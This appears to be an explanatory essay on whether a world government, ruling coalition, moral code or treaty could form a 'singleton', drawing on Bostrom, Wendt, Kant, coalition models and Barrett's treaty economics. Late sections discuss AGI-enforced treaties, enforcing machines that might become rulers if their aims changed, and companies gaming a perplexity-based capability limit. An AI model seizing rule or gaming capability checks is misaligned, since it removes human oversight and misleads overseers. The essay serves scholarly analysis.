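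None of these executives publicly endorsed an AI ruler, but "human control" could mean control by a dictator with an obedient AI or by the citizens of a democracy whose constitution an AI enforces. Amodei's insistence on democratic processes would rule out the dictator. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about control without changing their products, and according to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, who is Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

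His distinction between governing and completing tasks may be harder to maintain. As Mills reports, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people based on what the systems thought worth rewarding in them, perhaps guided by human values. Distributing resources could count as a task, but an AI that did it for a whole society would have a power much like taxation, one of Bostrom's examples of what a singleton controls.

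## How could a world government or a ruling coalition be a singleton?

A world government would be a singleton if it had the final say over organised force, its own revenue, and the admission and exit of its members. It needs control of force to put down a rebellion or stop a member from arming for one. It needs control of its revenue because a government that relies on voluntary contributions can run out of money during a dispute with its contributors. And if members may leave with their armies, they can become independent rivals, which a singleton must be able to prevent.

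A unitary world state would meet these conditions most simply, because local governments would have only the powers the centre delegated to them. A federation, which divides powers between the centre and its members under a constitution, could also be a singleton. In the United States, for example, the states have their own police, courts and taxes, but they cannot secede or fight their own foreign wars. The agency at the top of a world federation might consist of several institutions, such as a legislature, a supreme court and the body that amends the constitution. A looser league, in which any member could leave and rearm, would not qualify.

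A body with authority over only one danger is harder to classify. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have created one. Governments under such a body could still fight with other weapons and settle their own borders, so it would normally not be a singleton. But if it held the world's only nuclear weapons and could stop anyone from building more, it might be able to force any government to obey it on any subject. It could then be a singleton despite its narrow legal mandate.

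### Why the United Nations fails the test

Bostrom counts the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at "limited forms of world government". The United Nations has none of the three powers in full.

The United Nations has no army of its own. The United Nations (2015) explains that the founders expected members to agree to provide armed forces when the Security Council called for them. Members never concluded those agreements, so the Council has to ask governments for troops each time. The Council also cannot act against the strongest states. Under the United Nations Charter, its decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes out of fifteen, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any of the five can therefore block action against itself or an ally.

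The United Nations gets its money mainly from member governments. A state that falls two years behind with its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the United Nations cannot tax that state's citizens or seize its assets. It can admit and expel members, but it cannot make one stay. Indonesia stopped taking part in 1965 and returned the following year by its own choice.

The Security Council would be much more powerful if its five permanent members always agreed and backed its decisions with their armies. They could then overrule almost any other state. But the Council still could not stop one of the five from turning on the others, so its power would depend on an alliance that might break up.

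### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Most writers on world government in the past century asked whether it was desirable or attainable, as *Introduction to world state futures* points out. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) made the stronger claim that a world state will eventually form whether or not anyone intends to create one. He guessed this would take one or two hundred years, although his argument does not depend on the date.

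Wendt borrows his definition of a state from the sociologist Max Weber. A state is an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. For the whole world to have one, three things would need to change:

- States would stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats and would expect to settle their disputes peacefully.
- If a state did attack, all the others would treat a threat to one as a threat to all.
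- A common procedure would produce binding and legitimate decisions about the use of their combined force, and states would have to comply.

A world state of this kind could be quite decentralised and would not need a single leader. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies, local politics and even armies, if some common structure could command those armies when necessary. Wendt thinks that a "completed" European Union, extended to the whole world, would meet his conditions.

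Wendt's definition of a world state is stricter than Bostrom's definition of a singleton in one respect, because it requires the people under the state to regard its rule as right. A dictator who ruled the world through terror alone could therefore head a singleton that was not a state in Wendt's sense.

#### Why fear of war is not enough

The argument begins with anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority stands above states. Because states cannot be sure of one another's intentions, they arm themselves, and their neighbours arm in response. Better weapons can win wars, so states also compete to invent them, and war becomes more destructive over time. Wendt builds on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that nuclear missiles have made states as vulnerable as individuals were in Hobbes's state of nature. States now have a similar reason to submit to a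 common power.

Wendt does not think this reason is sufficient. States with nuclear weapons can deter one another, and they may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. Even if every state would be safer under a common power, none can trust the others enough to submit first. The common power would also need armed soldiers and police, who could threaten one another, with nobody above them to keep the peace.

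#### The struggle for recognition

Wendt tries to get past these obstacles with an idea from the philosopher Georg Hegel. People want others to recognise them as subjects with rights of their own, and some will risk their lives for it. Groups want the same from other groups. A conqueror can force people to obey, but suppressing their demands takes a lot of effort and resources. Hegel adds that forced obedience is also unsatisfying, since a master who thinks his slaves worthless can get little from their respect.

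Wendt concludes that unequal orders tend to fail in the long run, even though some have lasted for centuries. Mutual recognition tends to make orders last. Once two parties accept that each has rights, they belong to a common "we" with rules to defend, and over time this may change what they want as well as what they do.

He describes five stages, each of which has a weakness that the next one repairs:

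1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anybody. Strong states conquer weak ones, whose people later try to break away, while equals exhaust each other until they agree to coexist.
2. In a society of states, governments recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. The citizens who die in these wars put pressure on their leaders to stop, and more so as weapons improve.
3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully and recognise foreigners as individuals with rights. No state has to help another, however, if an aggressive government comes to power somewhere.
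4. Under collective security, states defend one another. Each of them can still leave, rearm and decide that others no longer count.
5. In a world state, a common authority enforces recognition, so it no longer depends on anyone's goodwill.

Wendt accepts that states could skip stages or fall back to earlier ones. He writes that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, their subjects would eventually have revolted, or the victors would have recognised them as full members and so created a world state by another route.

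The last step is the hardest, because the great powers have the most freedom to lose. Wendt expects destructive weapons to spread until small states and groups such as al-Qaeda can seriously threaten even the strongest countries. Weaker states might also federate and become great powers themselves. He thinks a rational great power would then prefer binding law to growing danger. But a great power might instead disarm the weak and watch them more closely. If it succeeded, it could become a singleton that recognised no one else's rights.

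Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today, as evidence of a long-run tendency. The fall is striking, even allowing for the difficulty of counting communities from three thousand years ago, but it does not show that the number will reach one. The number rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent, and a world of five or ten large blocs would fit the same trend.

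#### Why he expects it to be stable

Wendt calls an end state stable if nothing inside it would be bound to bring it down, though a shock from outside could still destroy it. A world state could prevent secession by force, but he thinks its stability would come mainly from satisfying the demand for recognition that had undone earlier orders.

Wendt argues that nationalism need not destabilize a world state, because nationalists also want recognition and a world state could last only if it protected national differences. Independence movements increase the number of states in the short run, but the new states can later join a larger union by consent.

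Wendt's own theory raises a less obvious problem. If a self needs recognition from somebody else, a state that includes everyone has nobody outside to recognise it. He answers that its citizens and member groups could recognise it, and that it could define itself against the violent past, much as modern Germany defines itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state.

He also expects politics to continue. People in a world state would still argue about poverty, pollution and status, and some would use violence. The authorities would treat that violence as crime, as states now do within their borders. Such a world state would still be a singleton, provided that the violence never grew into a threat to its top authority.

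### Shannon's objection

Wendt helped found constructivism, which explains world politics partly through the identities states form in dealing with one another. One of his best-known articles argues that anarchy is what states make of it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) accused him of abandoning this idea by treating a world state as inevitable.

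In the abstract of *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon argues that for a constructivist, history can move forwards or backwards, and a world state is possible but by no means inevitable. Shannon also faults Wendt's theory for needing people to struggle for recognition while making the outcome the same whatever they choose. Shannon thinks the theory distracts from a more useful debate about the conditions that could make a world state possible.

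Wendt had tried to answer this worry in the original article. He wrote that people can choose among many routes to a world state and can speed up or slow the process. He also warned that believing in an inevitable future can be dangerous, because Nazis and Bolsheviks used such beliefs to justify terrible acts. In his reply to Shannon, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), he added that thinking about an end state makes people aware of how their everyday actions contribute to it, offers hope that a world state will come about, and supports the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

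These points show that choices could matter on Wendt's theory, but not that every series of choices leads to a world state. States might stop at collective security and find it good enough. The weapons that are supposed to push them to unite could kill everyone first. Because Wendt treats every reversal as temporary, it is hard to think of an event that would prove him wrong. His argument gives reasons to expect continuing pressure towards a world state, which is relevant to the singleton hypothesis even though it doesn't make a world state inevitable.

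### Kant's objection to a universal monarchy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposes a league of free states to end war. The essay's *First Supplement* considers a universal monarchy instead, in which one power outgrows the rest and absorbs them. Kant accepts that separate states are in a state of war unless a federation prevents hostilities, but he thinks even a state of war is better than their fusion under one ruler. He argues that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy.

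Kant expects a universal monarchy to be bad and temporary. He defines despotism as a government that both makes the laws and carries them out, so that the ruler's private will replaces the public will. He contrasts it with a republic, which separates the two powers.

Kant prefers a peace among peoples who remain distinct. Differences of language and religion keep them apart and give them pretexts for war. But he expects that as culture grows, they will agree on a peace that rests on balance and vigorous competition, rather than on a despotism that weakens every power.

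Kant's view of a voluntary world state is less clear. In one passage, he argues that a state made up of nations is a contradiction. A state has a superior who makes laws and a people who obey them, so its nations would become a single nation. Later he writes that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Because states do not want this, he settles for an alliance against war as a "negative surrogate" for a world republic, and admits that the alliance would always be in danger of breaking down.

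Scholars read these passages differently. Thorpe's *Kant on the 'Guarantee of Perpetual Peace'* presents Kant as rejecting a single world state in favour of a federation of independent ones. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses despotism as a danger of a state of states created by coercion. This narrower reading fits the monarchy passage better, since Kant is describing one power absorbing the others. It also fits his statement elsewhere that a world republic is correct in theory.

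Wendt replies that modern technology makes it possible to enforce law across the whole planet, which weakens Kant's claim that laws must lose force with distance. He concedes that a world government would be remote from its citizens, but says large democracies already manage this problem through elected representatives and local government. He also asks whether the present system is any less despotic, when sovereign states can kill foreigners without having to answer to them.

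Kant and Wendt both expect an empire that rules without its subjects' consent to fall apart. Kant thinks its laws would weaken with distance, while Wendt thinks people who want recognition would resist it. Better surveillance could undermine both reasons, because it might let a ruler enforce the law anywhere and find rebels before they could organise.

### Why winning does not make a coalition one agency

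A few states or leaders might instead take control of the world together. After defeating every outsider, they would still have to deal with one another. The United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side until 1945, and within a few years they were preparing for war against each other.

Dictators have the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups and the breakdown of the supporting coalition among the internal threats they face. A dictator may respond by choosing officials for loyalty rather than competence. On a world scale, this would make a ruling group safer from coups but worse at dealing with an epidemic or a failing economy.

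The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled the problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each person in their model has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, a group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. Those who remain can then do the same to one another. People who are removed never return, and nobody can make a binding promise not to remove others later. Everyone wants to be in the final coalition and prefers a larger share of its power.

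Suppose four rulers, A, B, C and D, have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. D is by far the strongest but cannot win alone. The table lists every winning coalition.

| Winning coalition | Combined power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | The coalition holds |
| A and D | 13 | D removes A |
| B and D | 14 | D removes B |
| C and D | 15 | D removes C |
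| A, B and D | 17 | D removes both |
| A, C and D | 18 | D removes both |
| B, C and D | 19 | D removes both |
| All four | 22 | A, B and C remove D |

If anyone joins D in a coalition of two or three, D will have more than half of the coalition's power and can then rule alone. A, B and C foresee this, so they refuse to join D and remove D instead.

Suppose a ruling coalition has three members, A, B and C, with power 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third. But if A and B removed C, B would have 4 of the remaining 7 and could then remove A, so A refuses to join B. A and B each refuse to join C for the same reason. No pair can form without its weaker member, so all three stay. The coalition is self-enforcing, which means that its members uphold it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. They do not have to like or trust one another.

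This stability depends on the exact balance of power. If C's power later rose from 5 to 8, C would have more than half of the new total of 15 and could remove the others. Rome's Second Triumvirate ended in a similar way. Octavian forced Lepidus out in 36 BC, which left two rulers, and defeated Mark Antony five years later.

A coalition's stability also depends on how many members it has. Four rulers of roughly equal power could not stay together, because three of them could remove the fourth and then stay together themselves. Seven rulers could stay together because a majority would need at least four members, and a coalition of four, five or six would then shrink to three, so those who expected to lose their places would refuse to join it. In this model, coalitions of nearly equal members are stable only if they have 1, 3, 7, 15 or a later number in the series, where each number is one more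 than twice the previous one.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies which voting rules would survive if a group used each rule to vote on whether to replace it. In one version of the model, dictatorship survives, and so does an oligarchy in which any two of three members decide.

Real coalitions are less predictable, partly because nobody knows exactly how much power each member has. Attacking an ally can also fail or do the attacker more harm than good, so some alliances will last even when the model predicts collapse. Others may break up because one member wrongly thinks it is strong enough to rule alone.

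### What a coalition would need

A coalition can be stable without being a singleton. A, B and C stay together because each fears what would follow a purge, but this fear does not help them agree on taxes or borders. If they decide by majority vote, their decisions may also be inconsistent, as the discursive dilemma shows.

*The Countries' Relation Formation Problem* (2017) treats a group of countries as reducible to a single country if outsiders cannot tell its use of power from that of one country with the same total power. It also predicts that an alliance cannot achieve any common goal of this kind without internal cohesion. A, B and C might behave like one country with a power of 12 when they face D, but still be deadlocked over everything else. To become a singleton, they would need a way to make joint decisions and some protection against one another.

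The members of a ruling coalition could try to make binding commitments to each other. A promise not to attack an ally is binding only if a member that broke it would reliably lose more than it could gain from the attack. Among ordinary states, a stronger power can sometimes impose that loss, but no power is stronger than a coalition that rules the world. The members would have to create an enforcer themselves, for example by building AI systems to carry out a treaty.

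The members could go further and put every weapon and soldier under a joint command, so that C would have no army of its own with which to attack A. They would still have to decide who could give the orders. If any two members could, they might turn the joint army on the third, but if all three had to agree, each would have a veto and the army might never act. The soldiers would also have to obey the joint command even against their own countries. A coalition that solved these problems would be much like a world federation.

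Mutual monitoring requires less integration. C needs more than 7 units of power to overcome A and B together, so if inspectors noticed that C had reached 6, A and B would have time to respond. Removing C would leave A alone with B, who is stronger, so A would do better to insist that C give up the extra power and stay in the coalition.

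## Can a moral code or treaty be a singleton without a ruler?

The members of a ruling coalition could watch one another so that none of them became too strong. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would extend this arrangement to everyone and do without a ruling group. Bostrom describes how it could happen in four steps:

1. Followers of the code treat one another better than they treat outsiders.
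2. Once there are enough followers, and they can tell who complies, outsiders would do better to join.
3. Outsiders keep joining until everyone follows the code.
4. The code prescribes enough behaviour to coordinate world society in pursuit of goals.

A moral code could become universal and still direct very little of what its followers do. If everyone kept their promises and refused to trade with anyone who did not, the world would be more honest but might still have an arms race. To end the race, the code would have to limit weapons, provide a way to verify that states kept to the limits, and require followers to act against any state that exceeded them.

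### When joining pays

A simple model shows why the code needs good monitoring. Suppose people deal with one another at random. Following the code costs *c*, and favour from a follower is worth *b*. Followers recognise a fellow follower with probability *d*, and mistake a non-follower for a follower with probability *e*. If a share *x* of the population follows the code, a follower can expect to gain *xdb* − *c* from an average dealing. A non-follower can expect *xeb*, because some followers grant favours by mistake. Following the code therefore pays better when

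*x* > *c* / ((*d* − *e*)*b*)

The table gives this threshold for several levels of accuracy when *b* is 10 and *c* is 2.

| Chance of recognising a follower (*d*) | Chance of mistaking a non-follower for one (*e*) | Share of followers above which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% |

When *d* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.1, the threshold is 25%. If a smaller share of people follow the code, followers do better by giving it up, and it dies out. If a larger share do, others join, and each new follower makes joining more attractive to the rest. When *d* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.4, nobody gains by joining, because even if everyone else followed the code, a new follower would do no better than by staying out.

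The threshold depends on the difference between *d* and *e*, so a code can fail even if its followers nearly always recognise one another. If impostors pass as followers 70% of the time, they get most of the benefits without following the code. Professing a belief is much easier to fake than letting inspectors into a weapons factory. Better surveillance and lie detection would lower the threshold, but it would still be 20% with perfect recognition, because followers would still have to recoup what they lose by following the code.

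The code therefore needs founders who follow it before it benefits them. Only their share among the people they deal with matters, so they need not make up a quarter of the world. A code could become established in one city, or among one company's AI systems, and spread from there.

Everyone in the model is alike, but a powerful state may need few favours from others. If favour is worth only 1 to such a state, it would gain at most 0.8 by joining and lose 2, so it will stay outside even if everyone else has joined. Everyone could therefore follow the code except the rival most able to threaten it. To form a singleton, the followers would need to be able to coerce that rival as well as shun it.

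### Who punishes the violators?

Coercing someone takes a lot of effort, while withholding a favour may save it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish defectors provide a public good, so others can benefit from the resulting cooperation without punishing anyone themselves.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, suggested that a "metanorm" of punishing people who fail to punish violators could solve this problem. He simulated 20 agents, each of whom could gain 3 points by breaking a norm, which took 1 point from each of the others. An agent who saw the violation could give up 2 points to take 9 from the violator. Agents with high scores left more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random changes.

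Under these rules the norm usually collapses, because agents who leave the punishing to others score better. Axelrod then let agents also punish anyone they saw ignoring a violation, with the same point losses as before. The norm took hold in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run. Once agents are cautious, they break the norm only when others are unlikely to see them. An agent who sees a violation can then ignore it with little risk that anyone will notice. Forgiving agents become more common, and once punishment is rare enough, agents again benefit from breaking the norm.

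Raising the gain from a violation from 3 points to 10 made the norm more secure, so that it held in almost all runs. This happened because violations became more frequent, and agents who ignored them were more likely to be punished themselves. But the norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut the points lost by giving and receiving metanorm punishment to a tenth. They thought the lower figures were more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom at colleagues who say nothing about it. Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. An agent could lose up to 3,078 points in a round for failing to punish, while a violator could gain only 3.

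*The evolution of metanorms* describes another replication that generally supports Axelrod's results, so researchers have not settled how robust metanorms are. The simulated agents also cannot plan ahead, whereas people or AI systems that understood the danger of enforcement lapsing could occasionally stage a violation to check that others still responded. A universal code might need such drills, because its enforcers could go years without seeing a real violation.

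### A universal code could be a bad one

Metanorms can protect a harmful rule as well as a useful one. Boyd and Richerson studied two kinds of punishment in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992; summarised in Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, 2015). When people punished only free riders, the population could settle into a mixture of punishers, free riders and people who cooperated but did not punish. When people also punished those who failed to punish, punishment could make any behaviour stable.

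Suppose a code requires everyone to burn a tenth of their harvest. A farmer who refuses loses more to punishment than the crops are worth, and so does a neighbour who ignores the refusal. Every farmer may then obey the rule and make others obey it, even though they would all like to abolish it.

An experiment by Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), produced a mild version of this. Players in groups of four could keep their money or put some of it into a common pot. Each unit paid in returned 0.2 units to every member, or 0.8 in total, so each contribution made the group poorer. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish one another, and 3.4 when they could. In a separate experiment, more than half of the participants rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate.

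Real people may be harder to bind to a bad code than the 1992 result suggests. Krasnow and colleagues question whether people punish others for failing to punish. Smith (2020) writes in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* that individuals and groups seem to evaluate norms and shape them to suit themselves, whereas some theories expect them to enforce whatever norm they find.

Dissidents might also undermine a bad code from within. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a "secret handshake", by which newcomers imitate an inefficient population in public but cooperate better when they meet one another. The farmers who hated burning their crops could likewise pretend to burn them and share the grain with people they trusted. This would work only if the other followers didn't find out, so the accurate monitoring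 that helps a code spread would also help a bad one survive.

A universal code would also have to work across societies that enforce rules differently. Otto (2026) notes that cooperation may be universal in human societies but that the ways people enforce it vary. If one society expects public shaming and another expects a fine, each may think the other is letting violators off.

### Why broad treaties often require little

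One advantage of a treaty over a moral code is that governments can write down exactly what it requires. They still need a reason to comply, because no court can force a powerful state to accept a ruling. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied self-enforcing environmental agreements, which countries have their own reasons to keep, and found that they can do little better than no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

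*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995) gives an example with ten identical countries that can reduce pollution. If a country cuts its pollution by *q* and all ten together cut *Q*, that country's net benefit is 10*Q* − *q*²/8. Each country benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own. Each country outside the treaty chooses the cut that is best for itself, while members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

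| Countries in the treaty | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country is willing to join the first two, since it gets 4,600 whether or not it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The stable treaty therefore has three members and achieves only a small part of the possible gain. If all ten countries joined, any one of them could raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

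When a country leaves, the remaining members do punish it, by making smaller cuts. The FAO report (Barrett wrote it for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization) explains that this punishment is credible because cutting less is in their own interest. But it is usually too weak to keep many countries together. Harsher punishments are possible if countries deal with one another repeatedly. In one of the report's examples, up to 67 countries could then sustain full cooperation if they cared almost as much about the future as about the present.

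*A Theory of International Co-operation* extends the result to different kinds of problem. A treaty can sustain full cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains from cooperating are small, and for some problems even three countries are too many. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes the choice as one between "broad but shallow" and "deep but narrow" agreements, and argues that climate negotiations have repeatedly confirmed Barrett's prediction.

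A treaty could be a singleton only if it included every state that could become a rival and restricted those states in matters they care about a great deal, such as weapons.

### What the Montreal Protocol added

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, seems to have been both broad and deep. Revisions in June 1990 required members to end almost all use of 20 substances by the end of the century. The FAO report describes two incentives that the pollution example lacked. A fund compensated poorer members for the extra cost of complying. Members also could not trade with non-members in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and aerosols) or in products containing or made with them.

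The trade ban worked much like the favour that followers of Bostrom's code show one another. A country outside the protocol still benefited from a thicker ozone layer, but it lost access to members' markets. Each new member increased that loss for the countries still outside, so joining could become worthwhile once enough others had joined.

However, Barrett warns that the protocol may have achieved little beyond what countries would have done anyway. The United States had already banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that taking part in the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. If the country made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. These figures are for a rich country, so they don't show how much the fund and the trade ban mattered to poorer ones. But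 they suggest that ozone was an unusually easy problem. By contrast, a state that gave up its most powerful weapons while others kept theirs could expect to lose.

Small groups of countries have used harsher threats to enforce treaties. In 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom (on behalf of Canada) agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. They could search one another's ships, and if one broke the rules and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the whole treaty. All four would then have lost its benefits, so each had a strong reason to comply. A treaty that served as a singleton could hardly rely on this threat, because carrying it out would end the singleton.

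### Treaties that machines enforce

Barrett's countries have nobody to hold them to their promises. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could do this. He begins with a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It would build an AGI that understood the text and had the goal of enforcing it, then either put the AGI in charge or make all military and police machines obey the constitution. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goal.

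MacAskill thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, and that both might want to, to avoid the losses from war or economic conflict. Each country would need to verify that all military and police AI systems and robots in both countries were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill expects this to be possible, at least in principle, if people learn to read an AI's aims from its neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

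Reading the weights would solve only part of the problem. To rely on the treaty, each country would have to know that:

- the AI systems it inspected really had the aims that the treaty required;
- those same systems, and not substitutes, were running in the other country's robots and command centres;
- the other country had no hidden forces;
- nobody was secretly building new ones.

A country could honestly declare a thousand robots and still win a war with others it had kept hidden. To find the hidden ones, inspectors might need access to factories, data centres and power supplies, which governments usually keep secret for military reasons. The countries could build trust by placing a few units under the treaty at a time, but each would take its largest risk near the end, when it had few independent forces left and a hidden force on the other side would matter most.

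If the verification worked, the treaty would no longer need to be self-enforcing in Barrett's sense, because a government's own army would refuse to help break it. A treaty like this among all the major powers, covering war and the building of rival AI systems, could meet Bostrom's definition without a human ruler. The enforcing machines might become rulers themselves if their aims changed. Even if they did not, someone would have to interpret unclear clauses. In MacAskill's description of a constitution, the armed machines consult the AGI about such disputes.

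### Two proposals from 2026

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Two months earlier, the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

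An agreement between two countries avoids the problem Barrett identifies with large numbers of countries, and these two could do each other serious harm. But neither could tell whether the other was complying with guardrails that nobody had defined. In the threshold model, *d* would equal *e*, and following the rules would never be in either country's interest. Even a written rule about human involvement would be hard to check, because a drone strike approved by an officer looks the same from a distance as one that no officer saw. The incident channel could keep an accident from leading to war, but it would not reveal what either side wanted to hide.

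The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reported that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words.

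Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

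Kaplan's objections matter a great deal for a self-enforcing agreement because, if a company can build a more capable model while keeping its perplexity within the limit, others will mistakenly think it is holding back. That raises *e*, and the threshold can rise quickly with it, as the table shows. A group of tests would be harder to game than one number, but the companies would have to keep replacing tests as models learned to pass them.

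The companies would also need a reason to join. If several slowed down, one that stayed outside would still benefit from any added safety and might take their customers. Governments could give them a reason by allowing only participants to buy advanced chips or sell to public agencies, much as the Montreal Protocol limited trade with outsiders. The agreement would then rely on governments for enforcement and would reach only as far as they could cooperate.

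Neither proposal would create a singleton, even if it worked perfectly. Both cover only AI and would leave states free to fight over territory or build other weapons.

### Who could change the rules?

A code that everyone follows may not cover a problem its founders did not foresee. Suppose it forbids every weapon known when it spread, and someone then invents a microbe that destroys crops. Followers may agree that the code should cover the microbe but disagree about whether research on it is a violation. If each side starts to treat the other as outsiders, the code could split in two.

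A metanorm also makes deliberate change difficult. The first person to follow a better rule looks like a violator, and anyone who tolerates the experiment risks punishment too. People who would all prefer the new rule may therefore keep enforcing the old one. They could all switch on an agreed date, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, but Sweden had a government that could choose the date and announce it.

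A code without a government could include a procedure for changing it, such as requiring followers to adopt any amendment that two thirds of them approve. The followers would then act together as a legislature, and they could be a single agency in Bostrom's broad sense with no person or machine ruling them. Even if they shared the same values, they would need a way to count votes, publish the result and stop a minority from ignoring it.

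A code that nobody can amend or reinterpret may last for a very long time without being an agent. The people enforcing it would respond to violations, but they might have no joint response to a new disease or an approaching asteroid. Such a world would have one set of rules but no decision-making agency at the top, so it would not be a singleton under Bostrom's definition.

Treaties usually let their members amend them, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did in 1990. Members of an AGI-enforced treaty could keep this power by instructing the machines to accept any change that enough members approved. Like a coalition with a joint army, they would then have to choose between unanimity and majority rule. If every member had a veto, one could keep an outdated clause in force, but under majority rule, a majority could turn the machines against the rest.

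## How does a singleton differ from hegemony, unipolarity and empire?

Political scientists use "unipolarity", "hegemony" and "empire" for orders in which one state stands above others. People often use the terms interchangeably, and writers have applied all three to the United States since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A singleton could grow out of any of these orders, but a state can be an empire, a hegemon or the only great power without coming close to being a singleton.

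### What the terms mean

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other, while the others stay independent. The political scientist Monteiro adds in *Unrest Assured* that no authority stands above the states in such a system. Even the strongest state has limited power, so the others can often follow their own policies, especially on matters they care about more than it does.

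In the 1990s, many scholars expected unipolarity to end quickly because other great powers would rise to challenge the United States. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity could be durable and peaceful because the American lead was too large for any rival to risk a contest over leadership. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), Wohlforth defines a unipolar system as one in which "a counterbalance is impossible". This definition concerns only whether other states could match the strongest one. A country with no hope of matching the United States might still be able to refuse its demands.

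A hegemon leads other states, shaping how they act abroad without governing them. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) follows the political scientist Michael Doyle in defining hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy. A hegemon might decide which countries its followers could fight or ally with, but leave them to run their own courts and schools. A state can be a hegemon over two neighbours or a hundred, so Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth ask how much of a system it leads. Monteiro reserves the term for a state that controls the external behaviour of all the others.

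Empire is rule by one political centre over other societies, including control of their internal affairs. According to *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* (Nexon and Wright, 2007), the centre usually rules through intermediaries, such as local princes, and strikes a separate bargain with each territory. One province might supply soldiers and pay little tax, while another pays more tax and supplies few soldiers. Provinces with different bargains have fewer grievances in common, which helps the centre divide and rule. But the centre then has to justify those bargains to audiences who want different things from it.

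### Watson's spectrum

The diplomat and scholar Adam Watson arranged these relationships on a spectrum in *The Evolution of International Society* (1992):

- Under independence, each state makes its own decisions at home and abroad.
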